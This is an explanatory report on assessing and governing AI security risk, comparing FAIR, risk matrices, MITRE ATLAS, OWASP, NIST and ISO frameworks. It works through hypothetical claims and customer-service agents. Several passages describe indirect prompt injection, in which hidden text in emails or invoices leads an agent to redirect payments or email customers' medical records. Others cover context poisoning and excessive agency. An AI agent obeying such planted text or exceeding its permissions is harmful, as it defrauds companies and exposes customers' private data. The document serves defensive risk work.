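The Open Group recommends estimating probability and cost as ranges, such as a 10% to 20% chance that an earthquake damages a data centre, at a cost of between $1,000 and $5,000,000. It warns against tools whose results are more precise than their inputs, and against looking only at the worst case. This advice is easy to overlook in practice. *Understanding Generative AI Risk with FAIR*, published by the FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, includes sample output with no ranges. The output gives a 5% chance that employees leak company data through a chatbot in the next year, at a cost of $5 million.

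A range that reflects the retailer's uncertainty might be 0.5% to 8%, which includes the break-even point of about 2%. The head of customer service and the CISO therefore need to agree only on whether the likelihood is above or below that point, not on its exact value. They can also check how much the other guesses matter. If the control cut the chance of a leak by 50% instead of 80%, the break-even point would rise to 3%.

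Microsoft objects to multiplying likelihood by impact for a different reason. In a system used on a massive scale, a failure that happens once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day, so a low likelihood gives "false comfort". Microsoft recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare, severe failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. The warning is sound, but the error comes from using the chance of failure per interaction when the calculation needs the number of failures per year. A retailer whose assistant answered two million emails a year would expect two such failures, and the FAIR calculation would count both. Ranking by impact also has a drawback, because somebody can imagine a catastrophic failure for most systems that handle customer data.

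### The argument over risk matrices

The main objection to risk matrices is that they can put risks in the wrong order. A mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which seems common in security.

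Multiplying likelihood and impact levels can give the higher rating to the risk with the smaller expected loss. The UK's National Risk Register has used five levels of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. Suppose a company multiplies these by five levels of impact, where level 3 runs from $100,000 to $1 million and level 5 is anything above $10 million. A 6% chance of losing $150,000 scores 4 × 3 = 12, and a 0.9% chance of losing $50 million scores 2 × 5 = 10. Under STRIDE-AI's thresholds, the first risk is high and the second is medium, although the expected loss is $9,000 for the first and $450,000 for the second.

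Doing arithmetic with these ranks is misleading because a likelihood of 4 on this scale is about 25 times a likelihood of 2, not twice it. For this reason, FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, a set of comments on draft NIST guidance, objects to treating such "semi-quantitative" scores as a kind of quantitative method. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. The labels also cause confusion. Swisscom's security team found it unclear what "red" or "high" meant, according to ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*.

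Defenders reply that a matrix is for sorting risks, not calculating them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes it as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first and which need no further attention for now. Julian Talbot (2018) concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but criticises the poorly defined scales in Cox's example. Better definitions would make the labels clearer, but someone using a matrix for screening could still set aside the $450,000 risk in favour of the $9,000 one.

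A better defence of the matrix is that estimating risk in money requires knowledge that most teams lack. The National Risk Register's scale puts a 1.2% chance and a 4.5% chance both at level 3, even though the retailer's control loses money at the lower figure and pays for itself at the higher one. But a team that can't tell 1.2% from 4.5% won't gain that knowledge by choosing a figure. The monetary estimate still shows the team that its decision depends on something it doesn't know. For a company with two hundred systems, a reasonable compromise is to sort them with a matrix, keep any with a very large possible loss under consideration whatever their score, and estimate in money only where a spending decision is close.

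There is little experimental evidence on how well people use matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people. In the first, a sample of the UK public saw hypothetical flood risks, either in one of three matrix designs or in a short text. Across the two experiments, matrices were not always better than text. People understood matrices better when the labels showed how steeply the scale rose, for instance 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The participants were not risk professionals, so security executives might do better, but relabelling a matrix takes a company little effort.

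### What adversarial testing adds

Adversarial testing can improve the part of the likelihood estimate that covers whether an attempt succeeds, but not the part that covers how many criminals will try. In the STRIDE-AI case, the success rate fell from 80% to 15%, a cut of 81%, which is close to the figure assumed for the retailer's control. If each attacker made one attempt and the number of attackers stayed the same, successful attacks would fall by the same proportion.

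However, attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending ten emails instead of one therefore cancels nearly all of the control's benefit. To get the full benefit, the retailer would also have to notice and block the sender after the first few attempts.

Testers may also find an attack path that nobody had listed. They can establish how far an attack gets, for example whether a deceived assistant can open other customers' orders or only falsely reports that it has. That may change the impact rating more than any discussion would.

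A tester's successful attack proves that the system is vulnerable to it, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the system is safe. Suppose 150 independent attempts on the retailer's assistant all failed. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 2%. If the assistant received 5,000 hostile emails a year, up to 100 might work.

Even the 2% limit holds only for attacks like those in the test, and a criminal can invent others. Developers of ordinary software often try to test it exhaustively, but Breier and colleagues consider this "hard-to-impossible" for machine learning because the inputs are so large and the relationships inside the model are so complex. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report no new attacks designed to get around their email markers, so their 15% figure may be too low for an attacker who knows about the markers. The test result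 also stops being valid when the vendor changes the model. Passing the test is a good reason to lower the estimated likelihood, but not to widen the assistant's permissions on the assumption that nobody can deceive it.

### Ratings by executable rule

Two assessors can rate the same system differently, which makes a rating harder to justify to an auditor. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes having a computer calculate the rating from written rules. The rules draw on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and measures to counter them.

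An assessor first inspects specified evidence, such as configuration files and scan reports, and scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The software combines these scores into a strength for each protective measure. If a measure needs several controls, its strength is that of the weakest one, and if the controls can substitute for one another, its strength is that of the strongest. The software then rates how feasible each attack technique is, given the controls, from 0 to 3. If any core measure against a technique is missing, the technique gets a 3, the highest feasibility rating.

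Huang and colleagues ran 302 checks in which a program searched for inputs that would make the rules fail, and it found none. The checks show that the rules always produce an answer, that the answer stays on the scale, and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. Anyone who applies the same version of the rules to the same scores will get the same ratings.

They used the rules to rate 54 attack techniques against five open-source AI projects. They scored only 15 of the method's 62 controls because the others were not visible in the projects' public files. When they recalculated the ratings as if up to eight controls per project were at full strength, a summary score that adds up the ratings fell by 7% to 18%. The worst rating in each project did not change because other core measures were still missing. They also added an inventory of software components and an automatic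 code scan to copies of two projects. In each copy, the rating of one technique out of 54 fell by one level.

The human scoring was less reproducible. A second assessor scored the same 15 controls for two projects and agreed exactly with the first on 60% of the scores. Eleven of the twelve disagreements were by a single level, and Huang and colleagues expect them to have little effect on the results, but that may be too optimistic. In seven of the twelve, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not, and a 0 on a necessary control can by itself raise a technique to the highest feasibility rating.

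Some of the rules are also policy choices. When Huang and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which no control could substitute for another, all five projects got the worst score both before and after the improvements. An auditor can see which version a company used, but the company could still choose the one that suits it.

Huang and colleagues state that feasibility is not a probability, and their method doesn't estimate how often attacks happen. They gave every technique the same impact because they couldn't tell from public files what a system is used for. If the retailer adopted the rules, it could show an auditor why it rated prompt injection as highly feasible, but it would still have to supply the $2,000,000 and the 5% itself.

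## What do the shared frameworks contain?

Huang and colleagues took their list of attack techniques from MITRE ATLAS, one of several shared frameworks a CISO can consult before approving a machine learning system. The frameworks overlap a good deal, and several are unfinished. The insurer's claims agent is a convenient example for comparing them.

### Lists of attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems. ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, which many security teams already use. Both are organised by tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into the system or stealing data. Under each tactic are techniques, which are ways to achieve that aim, and some techniques have variants called sub-techniques. ATLAS also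 contains mitigations and case studies.

One technique, AI Agent Context Poisoning, covers attacks that plant text in the context an agent carries from one step to the next. It has two sub-techniques, one for the agent's memory and one for the current conversation thread. If the insurer's security team read this entry, it would want to find out whether the claims agent keeps anything from one customer's email when it opens the next.

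ATLAS added this entry in October 2025, along with a grade for the evidence behind each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in a research setting, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident. These grades can help a CISO respond to a vendor's alarming demonstration, but they don't measure how likely an attack is, because a single incident is enough for a "realized" grade regardless of how many companies were unaffected.

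The catalogue changes quickly. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, it had 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 a month later, and an update in February 2026 added more about agents. A company that checked its defences against the October version would have had at least 18 more techniques to consider by the end of November.

MITRE also applies the catalogue to particular products. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026), MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense mapped the threats to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The team looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which many different attacks rely on, because blocking one should stop several attacks. The centre's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes code, planned for public release, that lets a security team try one catalogue entry,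 prompt injection, on its own organisation's chatbot.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, is a non-profit known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project publishes two similar lists for AI. The third edition of the list for applications that use large language models (LLMs) appeared in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ranking:

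1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, such as use that runs up huge computing bills
7. Misinformation, meaning false output that people rely on
8. Hidden context exposure, such as leaks of the application's confidential instructions
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the document stores that a model searches
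10. Improper output handling, such as passing a model's output to other software without checking it

The entry that best fits the claims agent is excessive agency, which means that an application's model can do more than its job requires. The claims agent might have an email connector that can also delete messages, an account that can read every policy, or permission to pay any sum without approval. Each problem has a different fix, so the entry is more useful to a project team than a general warning about agents.

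The editors compared the experts' ranking with a large body of incident data for the first time. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026) that the data covered thousands of real-world incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection stayed first even though the records contain relatively few cases of it. The experts may be overrating it, or companies may often fail to recognise an injection because the log may record only an authorised agent making a valid payment. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and supports the project, said that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. This agreement is a reason for the insurer to begin with the agent's permissions.

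The second list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025), begins with Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker changes an agent's objective. OWASP links it to incidents in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data. The list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* summarises as giving an agent the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Security teams have long limited what an account can access, and least agency also limits how much an agent may do with that access without asking someone.

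OWASP has begun to go beyond lists. In September 2026, it announced that it had been given the Agent Control Standard, which is for enforcing limits on agents while they run.

### Lists of controls

NIST's main control catalogue, SP 800-53, has hundreds of security and privacy controls for information systems of every kind. An overlay is a selection of these controls, adapted to a particular use. In 2025, NIST began a series of overlays for AI called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It renamed the project COSIS in October 2026 to comply with the order on "Super Intelligence".

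The series is at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which covers models that produce a forecast or a score. Its two example uses are a model that predicts when machinery will fail and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The outline includes part of a sample entry for the control AC-06, Least Privilege. The entry calls for the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines", so the organisation has to limit the model's access as well as its employees'. The planned format also has a field for the code of the relevant attack in NIST's taxonomy, which would let an auditor see why the control is included.

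The outline's summary table lists eleven sample controls. NIST proposes to keep their requirements unchanged and add explanation to each. For one, vulnerability scanning, it also recommends values for settings that organisations would otherwise choose themselves. This suggests that much of the work of securing a predictive model is applying existing controls to new kinds of components. However, the sample is small, and NIST asked reviewers whether it should add controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

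NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated on 20 October, and the January outline is still the newest document on it. The volume on agents is planned last, so an insurer deciding this winter whether to deploy a claims agent has to adapt the general catalogue itself.

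NIST's overlays are optional, but organisations that use them need an existing security programme, because NIST assumes they have already put in place its standard set of controls for systems of moderate impact. An overlay may include an enhancement to a control without the control itself, so a small company that treated the overlay as a complete checklist could miss the basics.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released a finished catalogue, the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), in July 2025 as an extension of its older matrix for cloud services. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The model security domain has 13 of them, about 5%. Most of the others cover subjects familiar to security teams from any cloud system, such as data protection and logging.

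Entry IAM-05 in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix concerns least privilege, as does AC-06 in NIST's catalogue. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* matches the two catalogues control by control. NIST's control for access enforcement corresponds to three entries in the matrix, and its control for account management corresponds to eleven. A company that already follows NIST's catalogue has therefore done part of the work of following the matrix. It still has to read both texts, because entries on the same subject may have different requirements.

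The matrix is perhaps most useful for dividing work between companies. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the matrix comes with assessment and audit materials for providers, customers and others in the supply chain. The insurer rents its model, so it needs to know which controls the vendor is responsible for and what evidence to request. The Cloud Security Alliance also advertises alignment with "every major AI security standard and regulation". This alignment can save a compliance team a lot of cross-referencing, but meeting the matrix's requirements doesn't by itself satisfy a regulator.

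### Guidance on managing the risk

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, on 26 January 2023. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, and its use is voluntary. It covers harms of many kinds, including unfairness and loss of privacy as well as security failures. The framework has four functions:

- Govern covers the policies, roles and habits that apply to all of an organisation's AI.
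- Map covers the purpose of a particular system, the people it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure covers testing the system and tracking its risks.
- Manage covers what the organisation does about those risks.

At the insurer, writing a policy on who approves agents belongs to Govern, and noting that the claims agent reads strangers' emails belongs to Map. Testing the agent with hostile emails belongs to Measure, and setting the $500 payment limit belongs to Manage.

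Each function has numbered subcategories, which are short statements of an outcome. Manage 1.1 is closest to the CISO's deployment decision. It has the organisation determine whether a system achieves its intended purposes and whether its development or deployment should proceed. The framework sets no threshold for this decision. A companion Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory.

NIST is revising *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), which is still the current version. The framework now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. These changes should make little difference to the security of a claims agent, but they could widen the gap between the framework and OWASP, which ranks misinformation seventh among the security risks of language model applications.

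NIST's Cyber AI Profile is narrower because it deals only with cybersecurity. It builds on version 2.0 of the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that sorts desired outcomes into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) add three focus areas: protecting an organisation's own AI systems (Secure), using AI for cyber defence (Defend), and resisting attackers who use AI (Thwart). For each area, the profile proposes priorities among the outcomes and lists points to consider.

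Under outcome PR.AA-05 in the Protect function, the organisation sets, enforces and reviews access permissions and follows the principle of least privilege. Under Secure, the insurer might apply this outcome to the claims agent's account. Under Defend, it might limit the permissions of an AI tool that automatically locks suspicious accounts. Under Thwart, it might assume that AI-written phishing emails will capture some employees' passwords and restrict what any one password opens. The same outcome can lead to three different projects, possibly with different owners. Separating them this way could help a CISO whose colleagues use "AI security" to mean all three.

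The profile is still a draft. NIST published a preliminary version on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and held three online working sessions in April and May. The project page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". Megas and colleagues deliberately left AI undefined so that the profile would stay useful as the field changes. An organisation that adopts it therefore has to decide whether, for example, an old fraud-scoring model counts as AI.

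ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is the certifiable standard in this group. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, reviews and records through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An annex has 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. One control calls for a process to assess how an AI system could affect individuals and society. At the insurer, an auditor would look for that process and for records of its use on systems such as the claims agent.

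An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a stated scope, which may be one product line or one office. A vendor can show the insurer a genuine certificate that doesn't cover the model it is offering, so the CISO should read the scope first.

Google released its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 as advice to other companies. Its six elements mostly extend an organisation's existing security programme, for example by including AI systems in routine detection of and response to attacks. Google also publishes a map of risks and controls that separates the duties of model creators from those of model users. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) note in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that the risks include data poisoning, prompt injection, model theft and insecure model output. The control for insecure model output is to check the output before other software acts on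 it. In 2025, Google extended SAIF to agents, with the principles that an agent should have clear human controllers, limited powers and observable actions.

| Framework | Kind | Status in December 2026 | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Threat catalogue | In use, with frequent updates | How do attackers go after systems like this one? |
| OWASP Top 10 lists | Threat catalogue, ranked | Language models: August 2026; agents: December 2025 | Which weaknesses should we check first? |
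| NIST control overlays (COSAiS, now COSIS) | Control catalogue | Outline of one volume; NIST plans to finish in 2027 | Which of NIST's controls apply to this kind of AI? |
| AI Controls Matrix | Control catalogue | Version 1.1, June 2026 | Which controls do we need, and which are the vendor's job? |
| NIST AI RMF | Governance process | Version 1.0 (2023); revision in progress | Have we considered the harms and decided whether to proceed? |
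| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Governance process for cybersecurity | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments | What does AI change in our security programme? |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Published in December 2023 | Can we show outsiders that we manage AI systematically? |
| Google SAIF | Company guidance on threats and controls | In use since 2023; extended to agents in 2025 | How do we extend our existing security to AI? |

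### Following one attack through the documents

Suppose a fraudster tries indirect prompt injection by sending the insurer a repair invoice with hidden text meant to redirect the payment. The CISO's team would need several of the documents to deal with this one attack.

A security team looking up indirect prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in an invoice, would find it under more than one name. ATLAS lists it as a sub-technique of prompt injection. OWASP ranks prompt injection first in one list and Agent Goal Hijack, which describes the result of the same attack, first in the other. NIST's taxonomy also lists indirect prompt injection. The team should make one entry in its risk register and note the other names beside it. Otherwise it may count a single risk three times, or the adversarial testers and the auditors may not realise they are discussing the same attack.

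The team then looks for controls. Both control catalogues include least privilege, which for the claims agent could mean an account that can open only the policy named in the claim.

NIST's January outline also proposes two System and Information Integrity (SI) controls for predictive models, input validation (SI-10) and output filtering (SI-15). Input validation works well for a date field, because software can reject anything that isn't a date. It is much weaker for an email in plain English, because a malicious sentence can have the same form as an honest one. An enhancement to SI-10 restricts inputs to trusted sources, but the insurer can't apply it to an inbox that exists to receive claims from strangers.

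Output filtering is more promising here. The agent's output is a payment instruction, and ordinary software can check whether the account number matches the one in the customer's file. If it doesn't, an employee phones the customer. Like the $500 limit, this check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. No catalogue entry describes this check, so the team has to work it out from a general control and its knowledge of how the insurer pays claims.

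The AI Controls Matrix and SAIF both help separate the vendor's duties from the insurer's. The vendor can train the model to resist hidden instructions, but it can't limit the agent's account at the insurer or check the agent's payments.

After that, the team tests the system with hostile invoices. Measure 2.7 in the AI RMF calls for evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience, and NIST's outline includes penetration testing among its controls. The results go to whoever decides, under Manage 1.1, whether deployment should proceed. Under PR.AA-05, the insurer also has to keep reviewing the agent's permissions after it goes live. If the insurer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor may eventually ask for records of these steps.

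The team could make a mistake whenever it moves from one document to another, though some publishers try to make these moves easier. The 2026 OWASP list includes mappings to NIST, ATLAS and the project's own list for agents, and OWASP offers a separate crosswalk to established security, risk and compliance frameworks.

### Cisco's comparison of coverage

Chang and colleagues, who work on AI security at Cisco, compared several frameworks in December 2025. They were presenting a framework of their own, and Cisco sells security products. They rated how fully each framework covers seven subjects:

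| Framework | Subjects rated "Yes" | Subjects rated "Partial" | Subjects rated "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | AI security | Whole life of a system; supply chain | Harmful content; multiple agents and tools; images, audio and other media; unified integration |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Whole life of a system | The other six | None |
| OWASP | AI security | Whole life of a system; multiple agents and tools; supply chain | Harmful content; images, audio and other media; unified integration |
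| Guidelines from AI companies | None | The other six | Unified integration |
| Cisco | All seven | None | None |

The first four rows have only three "Yes" ratings between them, while Cisco has seven out of seven. Cisco's full score is unsurprising, because the subjects closely follow the principles that Chang and colleagues used to design their framework. They explain the ratings in an appendix but give no rule for telling "partial" from "yes", so another assessor couldn't easily repeat the assessment.

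Some ratings look harsh. ATLAS gets a "No" for multiple agents and tools, although in October 2025, two months before the comparison, it added techniques for poisoning an agent's context and modifying its configuration. Chang and colleagues also write that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls. This is true in that its mitigations are optional, but the October version lists 26. NIST's taxonomy is entirely about AI security but gets only "Partial" for that category.

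The comparison is also dated. OWASP has since published its 2026 list, and NIST's November 2026 draft concentrates on agents. Chang and colleagues discuss the AI RMF in their appendix but don't rate it, ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Controls Matrix, so a CISO can't use the comparison to judge coverage of controls or governance.

Several of their criticisms are still reasonable. They point out that ATLAS relies on documented attacks, so it will tend to lag behind new ones. A list of ten risks is narrow by design, and the AI RMF lacks the detail security staff need for daily threat modelling. They are also right that attackers combine problems that frameworks often separate, for instance by using prompt injection to make a company's chatbot produce hate speech. The security team may consider the hate speech another team's responsibility, and the content team may not know how the attack worked.

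Cisco's framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the first release doesn't fully map its objectives to controls. Some codes also have different meanings in the main text and the appendix. AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text and "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix, and OB-005 is "System Manipulation" in one and "Persistence" in the other. Two teams using the same code could therefore be talking about different attacks.

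### What the documents leave to the user

None of the frameworks sets an acceptable level of risk for the claims agent. The AI RMF expressly leaves risk tolerance to the organisation. Many controls in SP 800-53 have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. An overlay can recommend values for these blanks, but the insurer has to set the $500 payment limit and the $50,000 in yearly fraud that its board might accept.

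The user also has to set priorities. An insurer with one security engineer and forty proposed AI systems can't work through 247 control objectives for each one. Improper output handling comes last in OWASP's ranking for language model applications in general, but it could be the most serious weakness in an application that passes a model's output straight to a payment system. The Cyber AI Profile will propose priorities among security outcomes, and in the preliminary draft NIST was still asking reviewers how AI should affect those priorities. The OCC (2026), a US banking regulator, has published illustrative risk tiers, but companies in other industries may have to devise their own way of deciding which systems deserve the most attention.

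The documents are least specific about who may refuse to deploy a system. Under the AI RMF, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 has top management assign responsibilities. The insurer could satisfy both by giving the final decision to the CISO, or by giving it to the CIO or the head of claims and having the CISO only advise. If the CISO objects to the claims agent and the head of claims wants to launch it anyway, the insurer's own rules have to determine who decides.

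## Do shared frameworks help security and business leaders agree?

If the insurer's CISO objects to the claims agent and the head of claims still wants to launch it, they may disagree about how large the risk is, or they may agree on its size but disagree about whether the company should bear it. Shared frameworks can help with disputes about size because they give both executives the same terms and scale. It is much less clear whether they also help executives agree on an acceptable loss.

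### The case for a common language

The CISO might report that the agent is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, while the head of claims reports that it would cut the average settlement time from nine days to two. Both can be right without addressing each other's point. If both describe the effects on the company's money, reputation and ability to pay claims, a third executive can weigh the risk against the benefit.

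KPMG's *2026 Cyber and Technology Risk Survey* (2026) argues that a common language lets executives and boards discuss risk consistently and gives a company a measurable basis for its risk appetite. The argument is plausible, though KPMG has an interest in making it because it sells help with measuring cyber risk.

A stated risk appetite can prevent some disputes. Because an appetite is broad, managers also need a risk tolerance, which is the specific level of risk they may accept within it. In an example from NIST's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2023), a retailer's appetite statement calls for minimal disruption to its customer websites. The matching tolerance lets regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of their customers, a rule they can apply without consulting the board.

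The insurer could turn its board's limit of $50,000 a year in losses from automated fraud into a tolerance of about $4,000 a month for the claims agent. If losses went above that, the CISO could pause the agent without first having to persuade the head of claims.

Security competes for money with the rest of the business, so leaders need risk ratings they can compare with those for other business risks. A prompt injection is hard to rank against a shortage of claims staff. NIST notes that companies often translate such dissimilar risks into financial impact so that they can compare them.

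### How a system's risks reach the board

In October 2026, NIST published a draft revision of SP 800-221, its guidance on connecting technology risks with an enterprise's other risks, and invited comments until 7 December. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, Witte (2026) explains the value of passing risks up from individual systems and using risk registers to build an "enterprise risk profile". The draft covers cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains, industrial equipment, connected devices and AI, which NIST's announcement lists as "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft aims to describe these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, as companies do with their other risks.

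The 2023 edition, which the draft revises, describes the route in detail:

1. The team behind each system records its risks in a register.
2. Risk officers in each division combine these registers, remove duplicates and put the entries on one scale.
3. The enterprise risk officer adds the results to a register that also covers financial, legal and other risks.
4. Senior leaders choose and rank the most important entries, which become the enterprise risk profile.

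Instructions go down from the board, which states its risk appetite. Divisions turn that appetite into tolerances, and the people who run each system turn the tolerances into requirements. If this works, the claims agent's team knows what limits apply before it builds anything.

The enterprise register has separate columns for financial, reputational and mission impact. A sample entry in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn et al., 2025) describes the risk that retirements will leave the enterprise short of staff. The risk has a moderate effect on operating costs and the mission, a low effect on reputation, and an owner in human resources. A board member who can read this entry can also read one about an AI agent, because both use the same columns.

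In the same month, NIST (2026) also released a draft of its security handbook for executive leaders, the first revision since 2006.

### From a test result to a board decision

Suppose the insurer's testers send the claims agent 100 invoices with hidden instructions. In eight of the tests, the agent opens another customer's file and attaches that person's medical records to its reply. The testers trace the problem to the agent's database account, which can read every policy.

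A board can do little with "eight out of 100", so the project team rewrites the finding as a scenario. Quinn and colleagues recommend naming the source of the threat, the event, the weakness, the assets affected and the harm. In the team's scenario, a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, and the agent, whose account can read every policy, emails the fraudster other customers' medical records. The team estimates a 10% chance of this each year and a cost of $3 million if it happens, which gives an expected loss of $300,000 a year.

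The division's risk officer finds similar entries for a call-centre assistant and a customer chatbot. One team rated its risk "high" and the other "3 out of 5". When the officer asks for figures, the teams estimate a 4% and a 2% chance per year of a $5 million loss. These estimates add $200,000 and $100,000 to the expected annual loss, bringing the total for the three systems to $600,000.

Adding expected losses is correct even if the leaks tend to happen together, but the total doesn't show how bad one year could be. If the three leaks are independent, the chance of all three happening in the same year is 0.10 × 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.00008, or once in 12,500 years. If the systems share a faulty connector, so that one attack can work on all of them, the chance could be as high as 2%, or once in 50 years. A year with all three leaks would cost $13 million, and the expected loss is $600,000 a year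 in either case.

The board therefore needs both numbers. It has to compare the larger one with the insurer's risk capacity, the most the company can endure. Risk capacity gets more attention in the October draft.

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Test report | In 8 of 100 tests, hidden text made the agent email another customer's medical records. |
| Claims agent's register | 10% a year × $3 million = $300,000. Restricting the account costs $40,000. Owner: head of claims. |
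| Division's register | Three systems could leak medical records, with an expected loss of $600,000 a year. Restricting all three accounts costs $120,000. |
| Enterprise risk profile | Automated systems could leak medical records. Expected loss: $600,000 a year, and up to $13 million in a bad year. Reputational impact: high. Mission impact: moderate. Spending $120,000 would cut the expected loss to $60,000. The board should approve this by 31 January or suspend the systems' access to medical records. |

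The last entry gives the board a choice, a price and a date, but a board member can't tell from it that the 10% is a guess, or that the test result doesn't predict how many fraudsters will try.

The entry also leaves out the agent's benefits. If the agent saves $900,000 a year in handling costs, the board should see that too. NIST allows companies to enter opportunities in the same register as threats, and warns that losing track of opportunities can lead to overspending on protection. The chance to record these benefits may be the most persuasive reason for the head of claims to take part in the process.

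### Where leaders differ

According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), CISOs are still most concerned about ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Chief executives tend to worry more about the wider business impact of fraud. The difference fits their jobs, since a CISO has to get stopped systems running again and a chief executive has to explain missing money. A financial scale should help them compare these concerns, because both problems cause losses. For the claims agent, the chief executive's concern about fraud may be the better guide.

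Fifty-eight per cent of the Forum's respondents also said that cyber regulation helps CISOs raise awareness at board level. However, regulations are compulsory and most shared frameworks are voluntary, so boards may be responding more to the threat of penalties than to a common vocabulary. Boards that pay attention to cybersecurity also don't always have a clear role in it. Among respondents from highly resilient organisations, 99% reported that the board was involved in cybersecurity, but only 45% said it had a clearly defined part in overseeing it.

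Finance chiefs have different worries. In the second quarter of 2026, Deloitte surveyed 200 of them at North American organisations with revenue of at least US$1 billion. 59% said the biggest challenge in developing an organisation-wide AI governance framework was balancing the pressure to deploy quickly against the need to manage risk. This suggests that many finance chiefs feel both pressures themselves, rather than simply wanting speed while security wants caution.

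Finance chiefs' most common internal concern about AI, cited by 46%, was uncertain or unclear costs, because many vendors now charge by use. OWASP lists runaway bills as a security risk under the name "unbounded consumption". A finance chief and a CISO could therefore be worried about the same bill under different names, and a shared risk register would help them find out.

They may also disagree about who is in charge of AI governance. A third of the finance chiefs said the CISO owns it, and 19% said they themselves have the most responsibility for it. In Splunk's survey, 96% of CISOs said they were responsible for it. The questions and samples differ, and several people can share a responsibility, but some companies probably have two executives who each think they have the final say. Only one finance chief (0.5%) named the chief risk officer. In NIST's plan, a risk officer at that level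 assembles the enterprise register, which is a narrower task than owning AI governance but will be hard to do if colleagues see the risk officer as marginal.

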